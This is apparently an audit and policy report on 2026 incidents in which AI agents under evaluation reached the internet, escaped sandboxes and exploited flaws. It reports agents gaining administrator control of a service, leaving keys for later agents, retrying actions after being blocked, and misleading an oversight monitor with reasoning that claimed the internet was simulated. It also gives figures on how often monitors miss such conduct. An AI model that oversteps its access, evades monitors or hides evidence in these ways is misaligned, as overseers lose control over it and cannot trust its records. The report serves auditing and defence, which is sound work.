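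Suppose reviewers pick a fraction *f* of the 141,006 runs at random. Each of the six affected runs has a chance of 1 − *f* of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all six is very nearly (1 − *f*)^6. The chance of including at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^6

| Share reviewed | Number of runs | Chance of including an affected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,400 | 6% |
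| 10% | about 14,100 | 47% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% |

Even the largest of these samples would probably have missed at least one of the three incidents. Four of the six runs belonged to the Opus 4.7 incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. To find all three incidents, reviewers would have needed a sample that included both of those single runs and at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs. A sample of 39% of the runs had only about a 13% chance of including them.

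The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise an affected run when they see it. If they recognise each one only half the time, the chance of finding any in a 39% sample falls from 95% to 73%, and they would have to review 79% of all runs to get back to 95%. This calculation treats their mistakes as independent. If every reviewer is a copy of the same model and makes the same mistake about similar transcripts, reviewing more transcripts may not help.

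Misuse is especially hard to recognize in hacking tests, where it looks like normal work. People can also dismiss correct warnings. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes overruled automated monitors that correctly flagged an environment as flawed, so it stayed in use longer.

A connection test avoids the sampling problem because the open connection was part of the environment, so runs other than the six could have used it too. One test per environment, from the right machine, would have found the connection without waiting for a model to use it, and evaluators have far fewer environments than runs. This assumes that the configuration stays the same between runs. If it can change, the tester has to repeat the test, as the August practices require before every evaluation.

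### Monitors that a model's reasoning can mislead

Automated monitors could read every transcript, but they also have to recognise an incident when it appears in one. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on records of the first three Claude incidents. One was an offline monitor, which reviews activity after it has happened, and consisted of Opus 4.8 with instructions for spotting serious misconduct, followed by a second filter. Anthropic had designed it mainly to catch sabotage, but also expected it to catch unusually reckless actions.

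This monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning claimed that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to classify most of the model's actions as acceptable and flag only about 1% of them. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
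|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | flagged about 1% of actions | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | flagged the incident |
| Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool | would have blocked 66% | would have blocked 55% | would have blocked 7% |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions alone | flagged over 40% of turns | flagged over 40% of turns | flagged over 40% of turns |

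A monitor that ignored reasoning would have worked better for Mythos 5, but it would probably have missed the harm caused by the internal research model. The offline monitor probably caught that harm only because the model's reasoning identified it, since the actions alone did not make it clear. An evaluator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would mean more false alarms.

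Auto mode's instructions allow intended capture-the-flag activity. This may explain why it would have blocked so little of the internal model's attack, which looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

Blocking single actions also lets a persistent model try again. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block from auto mode by trying a similar action. Its changes were simple, and Anthropic expects that auto mode would usually have stopped these attempts. Under the August practices, the monitor should instead end the exercise and alert a person.

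Partners are supposed to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions, and may use fixed rules or another model to do so. A fixed rule could end a run whenever the sandbox contacts an unlisted address. The rule doesn't use the model's reasoning as input, so a persuasive justification can't stop it from triggering, but it would miss harm done through an approved connection. AISI's tests left the whole internet open by design, so someone would have had to write a list of approved addresses before such a rule could be useful.

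Anthropic built its newer live monitors with knowledge of the incidents, so the monitors may do less well against conduct that nobody has seen before. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) also reports that several of the properties of AI systems that let monitors catch them are weakening. Evaluators will therefore have to retest their monitors on each new model, as they would a sandbox.

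### What a complete inventory requires

Each of these methods can miss an environment or a set of records that nobody put on the list. Anthropic's first search missed the January transcript in this way, so its agents never reviewed it.

For an audit of exposures, the inventory has to cover more than the machines on which agents start. Auditors need to know about:

- every environment in use, including those run by vendors, and any old ones still connected;
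- every machine in each exercise, including the targets;
- every service that the sandbox can contact, and what that service can contact in turn;
- every credential in the environment, including those that designers planted for the agent to find;
- every place where one agent can leave something for another to read;
- every store of transcripts and network logs, and who holds it.

Places where agents can leave things for one another are easy to overlook, as OpenAI's package service was. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping and restricting unauthorised communication across internal and external systems, as well as any means an agent could use to keep itself running. They single out channels an agent could use to copy a model's weights or to use a model unmonitored.

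When a vendor runs the tests, each company may know only part of the full list. Irregular and Anthropic would have had to exchange their parts before an auditor could compare the access described in the prompt with the access the network allowed.

Comparing an inventory with a separate list can reveal omissions that rereading it might miss. Anthropic found its missed transcripts in roughly this way, when staff gathered records for a different purpose. An evaluator could also compare its list of environments with the developer's records of API use. Any use that matches no known environment would point to a forgotten one.

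### Guidance from governments

AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments.

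AISI already had experience building sandboxes. Its sandboxing toolkit, which METR and Apollo Research also adopted, was meant to help senior staff and technical leads decide case by case how much isolation an evaluation needed. The sandbox kept the July agents away from AISI's other systems, so it would have passed a barrier test. A connection test would have shown that the network was open, which everyone already knew.

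The US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed on 16 October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI systems, which the agencies call "super intelligence". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

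Much of the agencies' guidance matches Anthropic's list, including the advice to give clear instructions about scope and to test the controls before use. Where an agent needs network access, the agencies recommend a strict list of approved destinations and a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An evaluator who accepts this cannot dismiss an open connection as harmless just because the prompt doesn't mention it.

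Several of the agencies' other recommendations address problems from the summer's incidents. The agencies advise evaluators to discard infrastructure after one use where possible, which would have made it harder for OpenAI's later agents to find a key that earlier ones had left behind. They also advise evaluators to validate their monitors, and to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting agents resume. Doing so might have prevented the escape that followed OpenAI's restart in July. Finally, they recommend that organisations give affected outsiders a way to report incidents.

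The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that caused no incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An open connection that a tester finds before any model has used it could reasonably count as a near-miss. Recording such cases would help evaluators learn how often their configurations are wrong, which they cannot learn from incidents alone.

In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and testing the emergency shutdown. The three methods for finding exposures don't show whether staff can stop an agent that has found one. The directorate also warns against relying only on prompts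 or a model's built-in safeguards.

The Australian guidance covers only testing environments, not ordinary production systems, so it would not have applied to PocketOS or to most OpenClaw users. The US agencies write that some of their practices may also suit companies that deploy highly capable agents. A machine that runs a coding agent also needs a connection test and a search for stored secrets. Because the machine usually has to stay online, the tester would need a list of approved destinations to check its connections against.

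Neither the US nor the British approach makes these checks compulsory. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hopes to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, but that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. For now, an outside evaluator's strongest reason to test its network before every run may be that a developer such as Anthropic requires this for access to its unreleased models.

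## How auditors establish whether access was granted or exposed

A connection test can show that an agent has internet access, but not whether anyone decided that it should. A route that an engineer forgot to close looks the same from inside a sandbox as one that a manager approved. To tell them apart, auditors need evidence of what people decided, when, and whether they had the authority to decide it.

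### What counts as evidence

The most direct evidence that access was granted is an approval written before the access opened. A useful approval gives the approver's name and role, the date, the model and task covered, the purpose and an end date. An approval written after an incident shows only that someone was willing to defend the access later.

Configuration history records changes to firewalls, credentials and permissions, usually with the time of each change and the account that made it. Auditors need this history as well as the approval because people sometimes open more access than the approval allowed.

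Auditors have to classify access as of a particular date, because granted access can become an accidental exposure without anyone changing a setting. Suppose the online shop's configuration history shows that a developer connected the refund agent to the test database on 3 March, and the head of engineering had approved the connection for a trial ending on 14 March. The database's log shows that the agent queried it on 12 March and 2 April. The shop had granted the access used for the first query, but by the second, the approval had expired and the connection was an accidental exposure.

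Access logs also help auditors distinguish exposed access from acquired access. If an agent's first ordinary request to an outside address succeeded, the route was already open, but if requests succeeded only after the agent had exploited a flaw, the agent opened the route itself.

Logs are good evidence only if the agent could not alter them. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the package service, and an administrator can often edit a service's own logs. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Auditors should prefer copies of logs stored where the agent had no write access.

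When a vendor runs the environment, auditors also need the contract and the messages in which the two companies agreed on the set-up. The agent's prompt can also help show what was intended. Anthropic's prompts for Irregular's exercises stated that there was no internet access, which is good evidence of Anthropic's intent but doesn't show what the network allowed. A company's usual practice is weaker evidence. Anthropic wrote in its July disclosure that "most" of its cybersecurity evaluations run without an internet connection, so an auditor could not infer what anyone had decided about a particular exercise.

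Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as an engineer noticing an open connection and mentioning it to a colleague. Auditors should interview people separately and ask what they believed the agent could reach before showing them the records. Otherwise, people may adjust their memories to fit the documents.

### Three controls in NIST SP 800-53

NIST Special Publication 800-53, the main US catalogue of security controls, has separate controls that produce several of these kinds of evidence. Federal agencies must follow it, and many companies choose to. Three controls in its fifth revision, published in 2020, are particularly relevant.

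| Control | What the organisation does | Evidence it produces | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of user privileges, AC-6(7) | Checks at set intervals whether people and programs still need their privileges, and removes those they don't | A dated list of privileges and the reviewer's decisions | Access that nobody assigned |
| Configuration change control, CM-3 | Reviews proposed changes, approves or rejects them, and keeps a record | Who approved each change and when | Changes that someone made outside the process |
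| Penetration testing, CA-8 | Has testers attack the system at set intervals | A report of what the testers could reach | Whether anyone had approved that access |

At the online shop, neither a privilege review nor a penetration test would show whether the trial of the test database was still running. The change record would, but only to someone who knew which change to look for. An auditor who has only one of these sources can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

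NIST's baselines require privilege reviews and change control for moderate- and high-impact systems, but penetration testing only for high-impact ones. An organisation can therefore meet the moderate baseline with good records of what it approved, even if no one has tried to break in.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below is this report's own and does not come from NIST or any other standard. An auditor applies it to one piece of access on one date.

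1. **Did the system have the access?** If the system could only have obtained it, nobody has granted or exposed anything yet. The auditor reports a weakness in the barrier.
2. **Had someone entitled to decide approved it beforehand?** If so, it is an intentional grant, and the auditor goes to question 3. If not, the auditor goes to question 4.
3. **Is the reason still valid?** The auditor checks it against the current model, task and safeguards. If the reason no longer holds, the grant is excessive, and someone has to narrow, renew or withdraw it.
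4. **If nobody approved it, did anyone know?** If someone entitled to decide knew and chose to leave the access open, it is a grant from that date, and question 3 applies. If only other people knew, the access is still unauthorised, but the auditor should find out why their knowledge went no further.
5. **Did the system open it itself?** If so, it is acquired access, and both the barrier and the decision to rely on it need an audit. If not, it is an accidental exposure.

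Auditors ask about approval before they ask about the reason for access, because people can think of a good reason for almost any access afterwards. If auditors asked for the reason first, they might accept a plausible one and never discover that nobody had decided to grant the access.

An approval also covers only what the approver is entitled to decide. AISI could approve its agents' internet connection, but only the developer on GitHub could approve a change to the developer's project. Similarly, OpenAI's managers could not have authorised access to Hugging Face's servers.

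When the evidence does not settle whether access was granted or exposed, the auditor should record the answer as "not established" and list the missing documents. Treating a lack of evidence as proof of an accident would reward poor record-keeping.

### Applying it to hard cases

**Vendor defaults.** A vendor chooses the default settings, but only the user is entitled to decide who may access their data. OpenClaw's container installation accepts connections from the network by design. A user who knew this and put it on a public server granted the access, even if unwisely, while a user who followed the standard steps without knowing it exposed the control panel by accident. The setting is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to look for signs that the user made a choice, such as a note, another setting the user changed, or the user's explanation. The vendor chose the default deliberately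 and should review it as a deliberate decision.

**Inherited account rights.** An agent that runs under an existing account inherits all of that account's rights. The auditor should ask whether someone approved the agent's use of the account, because the account's own approval may predate the agent. By this test, the extra permissions at the financial firm that Guda and colleagues describe were granted, while the PocketOS agent's access through Crane's token was exposed. An approver who never looked at an account's list of rights has still granted the rights on it. Rights that the vendor's description of the account left out are better classified as exposed.

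**Outdated approvals.** AISI's approval of open internet access had no end date and nobody had withdrawn it, so the access was still a grant in July 2026. But the reason for the approval no longer held, because the models had become more capable. The shop's access became an exposure when its approval expired. End dates let software list expired access automatically. Access under an open-ended approval will pass every comparison between settings and approvals, however old the approval is.

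When companies misunderstand each other about access, the contract should show whose consent an internet connection required. Suppose an Irregular engineer deliberately connected an exercise to the internet, as Axios' anonymous source implied. If the contract required Anthropic's consent, the engineer knew about the access but could not approve it, so it was an exposure. If the contract left the network to Irregular, the engineer may have been entitled to decide, and the access was a grant that nobody explained to Anthropic. The companies' public statements are more consistent with an exposure, but they do not reveal how the contract divided that authority. A control in NIST's catalogue addresses this problem by requiring organisations that connect their systems to have an agreement documenting each side's security requirements and responsibilities.

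If a known, unfixed flaw gives an agent access directly, and someone entitled to decide accepts the risk in writing, the access counts as granted from then on. If the agent has to exploit the flaw first, the access still counts as acquired, but a deployment audit should examine the decision to keep running a capable agent in an environment with that flaw. NIST's catalogue requires organisations to keep a plan for correcting known weaknesses, and auditors can use that plan to find out who knew about a flaw and when they meant to fix it.

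The people responsible for a system may also not know that it has a publicly known flaw. To find out whether OpenAI's staff knew that their machines had the public flaw its agents used on 19 July, an auditor would need vulnerability scan results and any requests to install the fix.

### Why the auditor's own access matters

Auditors can't answer most of these questions by asking the model. If they had asked Claude during one of Irregular's exercises whether it had internet access, it might well have repeated what its prompt said and answered no.

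*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and read its outputs. It describes two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material such as documents, code, data and deployment details. Outside-the-box access matters far more for deciding whether someone granted the model its access, because an auditor could study every weight in Mythos 5 without learning who connected it to the internet.

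*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level gives auditors the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Typical length | Added evidence that bears on access decisions | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | The company's written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
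| 2, moderate | months at least | Decision records, escalation logs, information on past incidents and interviews across several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety and security | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | continuous | Deployment configurations, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year |

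A level 1 auditor relies largely on what the company says. In Irregular's case, this would have produced a sincere but false assurance that the exercises were offline. Level 2 auditors can compare policy with practice in the areas they sample, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues explicitly mention deployment configurations only at level 4, although level 3 auditors may examine any system they like. A level 2 auditor could therefore have the records of what managers approved without the settings that engineers applied. Auditors need those settings to establish an exposure, so at level 2 they should explicitly ask for the configuration history. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if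 significant investment began soon.

The paper also proposes that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, as auditors do in finance. For an AI system's access, this would mean treating the access as unapproved if the company refuses to show the approval.

Giving auditors deep access creates its own risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model could have been much more serious. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. An auditor's access should also have a named approver, a stated purpose and an end date, as an agent's should.

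### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents in Irregular's exercises. Under the terms Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, METR receives transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

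These terms are better suited than model access alone to establishing who authorised what. Transcripts from other periods might show how long the connections had been open. Employees who can speak freely might explain what they thought Irregular had agreed to. But the terms cover Anthropic's transcripts and staff, and Irregular built the environments and presumably holds their configuration history. Without Irregular's cooperation, METR might establish what Anthropic believed about the network but not why it was open.

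METR may also focus on the models' conduct. In July it set out what independent investigators of AI misbehaviour would need. According to the technology news site The Decoder, this included being able to run the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. This was partly to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

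METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents as of 23 November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement. But METR may have published one, because the list leaves out some of its reports.

METR worked under very different terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not require any redactions. In such a review, METR can judge whether a company's argument is sound but cannot check the underlying records.

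Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Such redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of an access investigation would need a similar list. If a company removed the details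 of an approval, readers would have to take the auditor's word on whether access was granted.

A narrow scope can limit an investigation as much as redaction can. METR's earlier study of OpenAI's agents excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training, according to the opening of the report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). The investigators could establish a great deal about what the agents did, but their remit did not include checking who at OpenAI had known about the message board before the July restart, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account of that.

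OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### The objection that the harm is the same

People whose data an agent has stolen lose the same data whether its access was granted on purpose or exposed by accident. During an incident, auditors should therefore concentrate on the harm rather than on intent, and staff should cut off the access before finding out who approved it. Outsiders deserve the same warning and help in either case.

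The distinction matters for preventing a recurrence because granted and exposed access need different remedies. Comparing network settings with approvals before every test would suit Irregular, but AISI's open connection would have passed that check because AISI had approved it. Requiring a written reason for every request for internet access would suit AISI. It would not have closed Irregular's network if the connection was the mistake that both companies describe, because nobody would have made a request.

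Who has to act also depends on how the agent got its access. The person who approved a grant, or their successor, can narrow or withdraw it. Whoever maintains the environment has to close an exposure and find out why nobody noticed it. For acquired access, engineers have to repair the barrier, and managers have to reconsider which agents they run behind it. If an organisation blames an engineer for a manager's decision, the engineer may close one connection while the manager keeps approving others like it.

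To check for recurrence, the approval needs to be reviewed again whenever circumstances change if the access was wrongly granted, while connections need to be tested again before each run if it was exposed by accident.

Some measures work against both kinds of excess, such as a live monitor that stops an agent when it contacts an unlisted address. After a serious incident, an organisation that can't establish what happened should carry out both kinds of audit. That costs more, but the organisation doesn't have to guess about intent.

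### The incentive to call a decision an accident

Organisations have a reason to prefer the word "misconfiguration". It suggests that someone needs to correct a setting, whereas a bad decision raises questions about whoever made it and perhaps about their other decisions.

An honest first account can be wrong in the same direction. Anthropic revised its July account of the incidents in Irregular's exercises, explaining that its wish to disclose them quickly had limited the first analysis. The revision concerned the models' behaviour, not whether anyone had approved the connection, but it is a reason to treat any early explanation as provisional.

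People can also have an incentive to present accidental exposure as granted access. An engineer who left a connection open may claim that a manager had agreed to it. A manager who does not want to report a security failure may backdate an approval. Auditors should therefore take dates from systems that neither person can edit, and check whether other records from the time of the supposed approval mention it.

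For every supposed accident, auditors should also ask which decisions depended on the failed protection. In Irregular's exercises, the open connection was an accident, but Anthropic chose to rely on a single unverified protection. Auditors who record these as separate findings can call the connection an accident and still have the decision reviewed.

Auditors should also look for records of earlier warnings, such as those OpenAI's staff had before the July restart. If a warning never reached the people who decided to carry on, auditors should find out where it stopped.

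Internal auditors know where to find such records, but they work for the organisation whose decisions they are reviewing. Sharkey and colleagues wanted both internal and external auditors to be able to examine a system at every stage of its development. Brundage and colleagues warn that external auditors may expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings, even if their fee does not. They recommend moving away from arrangements that make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The agreement between a company and its evaluator should also prevent the company from ending the evaluator's access to its records because it dislikes a finding.
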